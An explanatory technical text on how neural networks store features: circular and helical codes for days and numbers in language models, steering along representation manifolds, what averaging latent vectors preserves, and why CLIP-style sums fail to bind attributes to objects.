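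Any smooth decoder is approximately linear at short distances, so a small additivity error there is not informative by itself. It is more useful to compare it with the error we would get if the decoder ignored one of the two vectors, which is about half the distance between their separate outputs. In Daedalus, the relative distance between two decoded fields is close to the distance between their vectors, with a median within 20% of it. For vectors 0.2 apart, ignoring one would therefore cause an error of about 0.1, so an additivity error of 0.01 would mean that the decoder combines both. The usable linear region extends to the distance at which the two errors become similar.

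Differences between vectors also carry over from one field to another in this space. Mousavi and colleagues subtracted the vector of a sharp bump from that of a blurred one. Adding this difference to the vectors of unrelated fields blurred those fields, and subtracting it sharpened them. The difference works like the constant offset between "man" and "woman", but the paper gives only examples, covering six kinds of edit, and no error rate.

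In another experiment, the researchers encoded two snapshots of a simulated flow, found the midpoint of their latent vectors by spherical interpolation, and compared the decoded field with the true state halfway in time between the snapshots. For one type of fluid flow, the error was 1.4% when the snapshots were two time steps apart, compared with 7.9% for using one of the snapshots unchanged. When they were 20 steps apart, the errors were 39.8% and 55.9%.

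The experiments didn't compare the latent midpoint with a plain average of the two fields, which might do nearly as well over short intervals, when most points change at a steady rate. Over longer intervals, a plain average fails when something moves across the field. If a bump travels from left to right, the average of the first and last states has two bumps of half the height, while the true middle state has one full-height bump in the centre. The latent midpoints had the same weakness with moving structures such as sound waves. A more linear decoder would not fix this, because its output would be closer to the plain average, with its two half-height bumps.

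## Features stored on circles, spirals and other curves

Under the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, every feature is a direction. The best-known counterexamples are properties whose values form a cycle, such as days of the week. Monday is equally close to Sunday and Tuesday, and seven points on a straight line cannot all have two equally close neighbours. Lee and colleagues list six papers with counterexamples and eleven with supporting examples.

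### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each latent vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Two directions could represent every point on a circle, but both would be active at almost every point, and training penalizes active directions. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many similar directions, each covering a short stretch of the circle. Engels and colleagues grouped the directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the latent vectors from one group at a time and examined the shape the points formed.

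"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for shapes that don't break down into simpler features. A map of places fails this test because latitude and longitude can vary independently, and a list of dog breeds fails because no two breeds occur together. The paper ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by this test, and those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century came 9th, 28th and 15th. In all three, the points followed calendar order around a circle.

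A model can have such a circle without being able to use it. GPT-2 correctly completed only 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 and Llama 3 8B completed 29, so Engels and colleagues used these two models to test whether the circle affects the answer. They fitted a linear map from the latent vector of the day's name to the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

where k is the number of the day. They then moved the vector to the point for another day and set the rest of it to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the model's preference between the two answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

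### Averaging on a circle of seven days

If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees (360/7) apart. The average of two points an angle θ apart has length cos(θ/2), which is the earlier shrinkage formula with n = 2 and c = cos θ.

| Days averaged | Angle between them | Length of the average | Direction of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 51° | 0.90 | Between Monday and Tuesday |
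| Monday and Wednesday | 103° | 0.62 | Tuesday |
| Monday and Thursday | 154° | 0.22 | Between Tuesday and Wednesday |

Averaging values on a circle works only when they are close together. For the days of the week, the average of Monday and Tuesday stays close to both, but the average of Monday and Thursday lies almost at the centre, where there is no day. The average of all seven days is exactly at the centre.

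Restoring the length, which repaired averages of image noise, doesn't help here. If we stretch the average of Monday and Wednesday back to radius 1, we get exactly the vector for Tuesday, which was not one of the inputs.

The circles found in language models are less regular than ideal ones. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted Mistral's representations of days and months in three dimensions and found that the loops bend out of the plane. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured angles of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. At those angles, the average of two neighbours would lie 0.87 to 0.93 of the radius from the centre.

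It is less clear whether points between the days represent anything in the model. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests that the model represents time continuously. But when Gupta and colleagues used clock times, the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They also had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length along a separate direction, which distinguishes early from late, changed it by one to two hours.

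A point between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which one is correct. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly each sentence favoured one day. When a sentence favoured neither day, the latent vectors still lined up with one of the two but were 21% to 27% closer to the centre. The pattern was clearest for pairs two or three days apart, because the groups for neighbouring days overlapped. Llama therefore doesn't seem to represent "Monday or Wednesday" by averaging the two.

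### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers below 100. They approximated the latent vector of a number a by

h(a) ≈ C·(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …),

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C turns these nine numbers into a full latent vector. The first term places numbers along a line, and each period adds a circle. The circle with period 10 records the last digit, and the one with period 2 records whether the number is even. A line combined with one circle is a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix.

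The researchers tested whether the models use the helix by taking a problem such as 23 + 45 and replacing the first number's latent vector with a vector for another number. They measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the problem with the new number. In GPT-J, the new number's real vector raised the score by 8.34, and its helix fit raised it by 7.21. An approximation using the nine directions with the most variance raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. But the high-variance directions did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the helix doesn't capture everything about how GPT-J stores numbers.

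Averaging the vectors for two numbers on this helix can produce contradictory information. The average for 20 and 30 lies at 25 on the line and points to 25 on the circle with period 100. But both numbers are at 0 on the circle with period 10, so the average there indicates a number ending in 0. The vectors for 24 and 25 are close on the circle with period 100, but they lie on opposite sides of the circle with period 2 and cancel there.

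Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. This requires products, as in

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

so simply adding the two latent vectors is not enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that attention heads in GPT-J copy both helices to the last token, and that feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds days and months using its circles for ordinary numbers, rather than by rotating around circles of days or months. To find the month six months after August, it calculates 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the latent vector from the month question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or 114, not 2. The sum appears at layer 18, but they couldn't reliably find a circle for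 the resulting month until layers 22 to 25.

Just 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of this calculation, and they fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. This is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day at a point before the model had used it in a calculation, because the circle can represent that day even if the model doesn't calculate by moving around the circle.

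Wave-like codes for numbers are common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their input embeddings of numbers. In six models, probes based on sine waves usually identified numbers in ordinary sentences with over 90% accuracy, including numbers left out of the probes' training.

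Fitting a shape to latent vectors doesn't show which concept the shape belongs to. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined two-digit addition and multiplication in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had used. They compared six shapes, including lines, circles and helices. In all 338 comparisons with strong evidence for one shape, that shape was either a helix whose radius changes with the number or a torus, which combines two circles.

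Many of these shapes may come from related concepts. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape that seems to represent the last digit may instead represent the product 21. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of such related concepts and refitted the shapes. By their criterion, only 19% of 1,330 cases had a shape that related concepts did not explain. Changing only the directions that a shape occupies had about 61% of the effect of changing everything a linear probe had found, so the shapes influence the answers. Only 46 cases passed all their tests, a count they consider conservative because each test had a strict threshold.

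Points between stored values can also mark an unresolved calculation. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The last layer's vectors formed clusters around the ten digits, with continuous paths between them. A vector's position on its path depended on the amount carried over from the columns to the right, before rounding down. A vector with a carry of 0.9 therefore lay closer to the next digit's cluster than one with a carry of 0.1, although both carries round down to 0. The model's errors were concentrated in the gaps between clusters, where the average of two neighbouring digits' vectors would probably also lie.

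### Position stored by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a way of storing sequences that uses neither a separate direction nor a curve for each position. They trained GRUs, recurrent networks that keep a single latent vector and update it with each token, to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them. The smallest networks, with latent vectors of 48 and 64 numbers, repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly.

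The researchers first looked for a linear code in which each position in the sequence has its own group of dimensions. They trained a rotation of the latent space to separate these groups, then replaced the values in one position's group with those from another sequence. If the code were linear, the network should repeat the original sequence with only that token changed. They also tried giving each pair of neighbouring tokens its own group.

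Neither test worked on the smallest networks. Their gates, which control how much of each new token enters the latent vector, closed gradually over the sequence. This suggested a third possibility, that the network stores every token in the same dimensions but at a different scale for each position. To replace token A with token B, the researchers therefore added B's learned vector minus A's, multiplied by the scale for that position. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence.

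| Size of latent vector | One group per position | One group per pair | Scaled token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The evidence that the small networks store position by size is that both linear tests failed on them. The last column alone doesn't prove this, because scaled vectors also worked on large networks with a linear code. The search method found a linear code in equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as input, so the method itself didn't cause the failures. A linear probe and a small neural network both failed to read the whole sequence from the latent vector at once. Only probes that removed the tokens one at a time succeeded.

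A simplified version shows why. Suppose the network stores the sequence b, d, a as

b + 0.1d + 0.01a.

The output layer detects the strongest token, b. The network then receives b as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves d as the strongest. With 30 possible tokens, the network has to distinguish only 30 directions, instead of 270, one for each combination of token and position.

The stored vector is still a sum, but averaging two of them confuses the reader. The average of b + 0.1d and a + 0.1c is

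0.5b + 0.5a + 0.05d + 0.05c.

If the network outputs b and subtracts it at full strength, the strongest remaining token is a. The network would therefore output it second, even though it came first in its own sequence. Csordás and colleagues note that this code suits only tasks that require recalling tokens in a fixed order, and that they have not shown it in transformers.

### Curves that still add to other features

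Circles and helices are compatible with a broader kind of linearity. The seven days need only a flat plane within a space of thousands of dimensions, and the vector for the day can still add to the vectors for everything else in the sentence. Engels and colleagues call their features linear in this sense. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes the idea as

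x = φ₁(z₁) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + η,

where zᵢ is the value of one concept, such as the day, φᵢ places that value on a curve, and η contains the rest of the meaning. Such a curve, or a surface for a concept with two dimensions, is called a representation manifold.

If this equation holds, averaging affects each concept separately. Averaging many sentences about Monday preserves the vector for Monday and blends only the contexts. Averaging sentences about Monday and Thursday nearly erases the day but preserves anything else the sentences share, such as their language.

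Engels and colleagues and Modell proposed this as a hypothesis, and Gupta and colleagues tested it directly. They took thousands of web page excerpts, each ending in the name of a day, and made seven versions of each, one for every day. If context and day add, changing the context should shift all seven points by the same amount. At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, the points for a single day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius. Subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius. If the shifts had been unrelated across the seven days, the scatter would have fallen by only about 7%. Context and day therefore add approximately, at least in the plane of the circle at that layer.

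Modell and colleagues also suggest a reason for the curves. If a network stores a number z only along a line, a linear reader can calculate only linear functions of z. If it stores z as (z, z²), a linear reader can also calculate z². This changes the averaging example from the beginning. The stored vectors for 1 and 3 are now (1, 1) and (3, 9), and their average is (2, 5). A linear reader returns 5 for the square, which is the average of 1 and 9. But the vector for 2 is (2, 4), so (2, 5) doesn't represent any number, and a nonlinear reader might handle it badly.

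### Steering along curves

A straight line between two latent vectors passes through their average, so steering along it also tests averaging. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along straight lines and curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the latent vectors at layer 28 for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through these averages. For each pair of answers, they replaced the model's vector with points along either the curve or the straight line.

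The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the midpoint, unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any valid answer. The table shows how much the output probabilities differed from those the model normally produces, added up along each path.

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
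| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

These scores don't measure curvature error, because they would penalize even a perfectly linear readout. Halfway between Monday and Thursday, such a readout would give each of those two days half the probability, whereas the model's normal answers favour one day and its neighbours. The unrelated words are better evidence that the later layers don't read the average linearly.

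Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Points on the straight line between the representations of two positions decoded to a blurred or ambiguous car, while following the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. The curve avoids the two overlaid images that a linear decoder would produce, but fitting it requires examples of the positions in between.

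Modell applied the idea to dates by fitting a curve to Llama 2 7B's latent vectors for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Moving the vectors along this curve could make the model output a chosen release year.

The smooth results for weekdays depend on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector around the circle at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the output changed in steps, staying nearly constant around each day and changing quickly in between. In Llama, moving along the circle between days affected later layers 3.7 times as much as moving the same distance at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Janiak and colleagues had found similar jumps when blending whole prompts.

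Even the average of Monday and Tuesday, at 0.90 of the radius, therefore lies where a small change can switch the model from one day to the other. Few layers remain after layer 28 to sharpen the difference. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, which have no values in between, and left continuous properties such as colour for future work.

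## What a sum cannot keep: order and pairing

The average of Monday and Thursday loses the day because the days lie on a circle. An encoder that stored everything as directions and added them up would avoid this problem, but it would have another. It would give these two scenes the same vector:

red cube and blue sphere: v(red) + v(cube) + v(blue) + v(sphere)

blue cube and red sphere: v(blue) + v(cube) + v(red) + v(sphere)

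Similarly, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both become v(dog) + v(bites) + v(man). Nothing computed from that sum alone can distinguish the two sentences, so a more linear network would not help. Lo (2026) proves in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* that if a caption's vector depends only on which words it contains, matching images to such swapped captions can't be more accurate than chance. Researchers call the missing ability binding, because it ties each property to its object.

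### Tests with swapped captions

CLIP represents each image and each caption as a single vector. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP and other image-text models on 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. For example, one caption describes a tree in a shopping cart, and the other a shopping cart in a tree. An item counts toward the text score if the model picks the right caption for both photographs, toward the image score if it picks the right photograph for both captions, and toward the group score if it does both. A model that scored pairs at random would get all four choices right on one sixth of items, because both correct pairs have to score higher than both wrong ones.

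| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

CLIP can get a group score below chance without having learned the pairings backwards. If one photograph is slightly more similar than the other to both captions, the model picks it twice and fails the item.

Some Winoground items are difficult for other reasons, such as long captions. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) reports that the average text score across four models was 47.2% for captions of up to five words and 18.5% for captions of more than ten. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) uses simpler computer-generated scenes with two objects. CLIP chose the correct caption over the swapped one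 in 50% to 56% of cases, where guessing gives 50%.

Newer models of this type have the same weakness. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) built pairs of artificial scenes that differ only in a swapped colour, size, material or quantity. They first compared whole images with whole captions. Then, using the same encoders, they cut each image into crops and each caption into phrases such as "black cat", found the most similar crop for each phrase, and averaged these similarities. The table shows group scores, for which chance is again 16.7%.

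| Model | Whole image and caption | Crops and phrases | Crops and phrases, colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4% | 24.9% | 76.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.5% | 47.6% | 94.9% |
| SigLIP 2, giant version | 4.8% | 56.4% | 96.2% |
| Perception Encoder | 8.5% | 44.7% | 91.3% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 3.8% | 52.9% | 97.4% |

The encoders can evidently match a crop of a red cube with the phrase "red cube". But this doesn't show that the vector of the whole caption contains the pairing, because the software supplies the pairing by splitting the caption into phrases. Swapped sizes remained difficult, with scores of at most 18.1%, perhaps because a crop hides an object's size relative to the others.

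In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026), OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2 and Qwen3 scored 12 to 17 points lower when judging the parts of a scene jointly than when judging them separately, but CE-CLIP scored 9 to 11 points higher on joint judgments.

A model that processes the image and text together doesn't have to compress each into one vector. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports a Winoground score of 69.75% for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4.1. This rose to 91.38% under a looser rule, which uses the model's scores to choose between the two complete ways of matching the photographs and captions. The higher figure can't fairly be compared with the human score of 85.5%, because the human score comes from the stricter rule and guessing succeeds half the time under the looser one.

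### Missing or misaligned

CLIP could fail because its vectors lack the pairing or because the cosine comparison doesn't use it. To find out which, Koishigarina and colleagues trained separate linear probes on image vectors and caption vectors to predict the colour (or a similar attribute) of one particular object. On combinations left out of training, the probes were right 95% to 99% of the time for images and 99% to 100% for captions.

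The paper compares these results with random guessing among all the attributes, which would be right 12% or 25% of the time. A fairer baseline is about 50%, because a probe could guess between the two colours in a scene even if the vector recorded only which colours were present. The measured accuracy is far above 50% too, so CLIP's vectors do contain the pairing. As scenes get more crowded, accuracy falls to about 60% for images but stays above 80% for captions.

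The image and caption encoders seem to store the pairing in different directions. Suppose the third number of an image vector is 1 for "red cube, blue sphere" and −1 for "blue cube, red sphere", and the fourth number of a caption vector does the same. A dot product only multiplies numbers in the same position, so the pairing has no effect on the result. A matrix that moves the fourth number of the caption vector to the third position would make the result depend on the pairing.

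Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix, using swapped captions as wrong answers and leaving both encoders unchanged. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on one set of scenes and from 50% to 94% on another. But the correction may not carry over to very different images. Miranda and colleagues trained a small transformer on CLIP's whole-image and whole-caption vectors from ordinary photographs, and its group score on their artificial scenes was only 1.2%. The same kind of transformer scored 15.1% when given CLIP's separate vectors for image patches and words, and 30.0% when given those from Perception Encoder.

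In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) measured how much of the variance in CLIP's vectors depends on which colour goes with which shape. A sum of one vector per object, such as "red cube", explained 92% of the variance in caption vectors and 84% in image vectors. A sum of separate colour and shape vectors explained 84% and 71%. When they subtracted these colour and shape vectors, probes could still identify the objects in 99% of captions and 85% of images. The pairing therefore lies mostly in the small part of the variance that a sum of properties misses, so an encoder can score well on additivity because of the other information it stores.

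CLIP's training gives it little reason to align this part. It learns to pick the right caption for an image from among captions of other images, and these usually contain different words. Lo proves that the most a model can gain by also learning the pairings is about

(π + π′) log 2,

where π is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps and π′ is the share that happen to contain the same words. (A further term is tiny if captions with different words are easy to tell apart.) If both kinds together make up one caption in 10,000, the gain is at most 0.00007, while guessing between two captions costs 0.69.

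Adding swapped captions to the training data increases this reward, but the improvement can be limited to some kinds of images. Miranda and colleagues report that NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained this way, raised accuracy on swapped captions for ordinary photographs from 63.3% to 76.6%. Its group score on the artificial scenes was 1.8%, hardly better than CLIP's.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argued in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the problem is unavoidable because no space of this kind can both recognize objects and bind attributes to them. Their proof places the vector for two objects exactly at the rescaled sum of the objects' vectors, where it is most similar to both. But to recognize the objects, the vector only has to be more similar to them than to absent objects, so it can move away from the sum to record the pairing. Lo proves that vectors meeting both requirements exist, at least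 when the requirements are formulated slightly differently.

### Binding before adding

A sum can preserve the pairing if the encoder combines each property with its object before adding the results. Vector-symbolic architectures, a family of methods for storing structured information in vectors, do this by binding each filler (the content) to a role (its place in the structure). *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (2022) traces the approach to work by Smolensky in 1990 and Plate in 1995.

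Smolensky's method uses the tensor product f ⊗ r, a table of every number in the filler f multiplied by every number in the role r. Let red be (1, 0) and blue be (0, 1), and let the roles cube and sphere also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). With rows for the colours and columns for the shapes, the scenes are now different:

| red ⊗ cube + blue ⊗ sphere | cube | sphere |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 1 |

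| blue ⊗ cube + red ⊗ sphere | cube | sphere |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 1 |
| blue | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the table by the cube's role vector picks out the first column, which is the cube's colour. This step, called unbinding, is linear. The drawback is the table's size, since fillers and roles of 100 numbers each need a table of 10,000 numbers.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe an alternative that keeps the original size. It stores two fillers x and y as Ax + By, where A and B are different matrices for the two roles. For example, the cube's matrix could leave a colour unchanged and the sphere's could double it:

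red cube, blue sphere: (1, 0) + 2(0, 1) = (1, 2)

blue cube, red sphere: (0, 1) + 2(1, 0) = (2, 1).

Two numbers are enough to distinguish the four possible scenes, but a linear reader cannot recover the cube's colour from them. Two red objects give (3, 0), two blue ones give (0, 3), and the other two scenes lie between these points on a straight line, along which the cube alternates between red and blue. The recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues used a similar code, with a different scale for each position in a sequence. In larger spaces, random rotations can serve as A and B. They turn the same colour into two nearly perpendicular directions, which a linear reader can tell apart, but the space must then hold twice as many directions.

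Binding preserves the pairing within a scene, but averaging several scenes loses it. The average of the two tables above has 0.5 in every cell, and so does the average of a scene with two red objects and a scene with two blue objects. The average shows how often each object had each colour, but not which colours occurred together.

Nested structures, such as a clause within a clause, are also hard to keep. If each level binds b parts, combines them, and rescales the result to length 1, Lo shows that swapping two of the innermost parts changes the cosine similarity by 2/bᴰ after D levels. With two parts per level, the change is 0.5 after two levels and 0.25 after three. Lo estimates that the smallest change a linear reader can reliably detect in 512 dimensions is 0.44, so only two levels would remain readable.

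### Bound pairs in trained networks

Some networks learn a form of binding by themselves. Uselis and colleagues trained small CLIP-like models on artificial scenes. With enough variety in the training data, the models recognized new combinations almost perfectly. A formula that added one vector per property could predict which properties the models' vectors contained, but not how those properties were paired. Adding products of property vectors let the formula capture the pairing, even for new combinations. This expanded formula failed to recover the objects from CLIP's own vectors, so CLIP seems to store pairings less systematically.

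Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether language models store sentences as sums of bound pairs. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, and approximated the model's vector by

h ≈ W(actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + b,

where the matrix W converts the tensor product into a latent vector. They trained W, b and the filler and role vectors together. The formula explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models. In three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, it explained over 60% of the variance in the vector of the final full stop.

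The fitted formulas also gave linear probes for the subject, verb and object that were about as accurate as trained probes, and offsets for sentence analogies that worked at least as well as offsets computed from real vectors. The analogy test was stricter than the usual test for word vectors because it kept the input sentences among the possible answers.

Zhang and McCoy then changed the models' latent vectors while the models completed sentences such as "the student will be seen by the". Replacing a vector with one from a sentence about a linguist can make the model answer "linguist" instead of "actor". A replacement calculated from the formula had almost exactly the same effect as the model's own vector at every layer and position, with a correlation of at least 0.9998. The structure therefore captures information that the models use.

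A good fit alone is weaker evidence for shared fillers and roles than it seems. The filler vectors in the last experiment had 128 numbers, more than the 82 occupations and verbs, which is enough for the formula to give "actor as subject" and "actor as object" unrelated vectors. A good fit may therefore show only that the representation is close to a sum of such vectors. A better test is to apply the formula to combinations of word and role left out of its training. Zhang and McCoy report that it works for these, in what they call an exploratory experiment. All the sentences had the same simple structure, so it is unclear how well the formula would describe ordinary text.

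### How a transformer marks tokens before averaging

Averaging word vectors always loses their order. Adding a vector for each position does not solve this, because

(dog + p₁) + (bites + p₂) + (man + p₃) = (man + p₁) + (bites + p₂) + (dog + p₃).

Position information helps only if it affects how the tokens are processed. Attention can use it to copy information from a particular place. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a layer that adds information about the previous token to each token:

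tᵢ′ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁.

The sum for "dog bites man" is now dog + bites + man + A(dog + bites), while the sum for "man bites dog" ends in A(man + bites), so the two sentences have different averages.

This is still not enough for "red cube, blue sphere". The copied part of its sum is A(red + cube + blue), and the swapped phrase gives A(blue + cube + red), which is the same. The transformer needs a nonlinear step before the average. If a is 1 for the token "cube" and b is 1 for a token that follows "red", a ReLU in the feed-forward block can compute

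max(0, a + b − 1).

The result is 1 only for a "cube" that follows "red", so the average over the four tokens contains 0.25 for the first phrase and 0 for the swapped one. A linear reader can detect this difference.

Contextual vectors can lose less information than word vectors when averaged, because the encoder binds words together nonlinearly before the average is taken. This can also help with phrases whose meaning is not the sum of their parts, such as Guo and colleagues' example "hot dog". An average of word vectors always contains "hot" and "dog", but a transformer can first change both tokens' vectors to represent the food. The encoder still has to learn to do this in a form that the model that reads the average can use, which is probably one reason training the encoder mattered so much in Feldman and Artzi's experiments on compressed texts.
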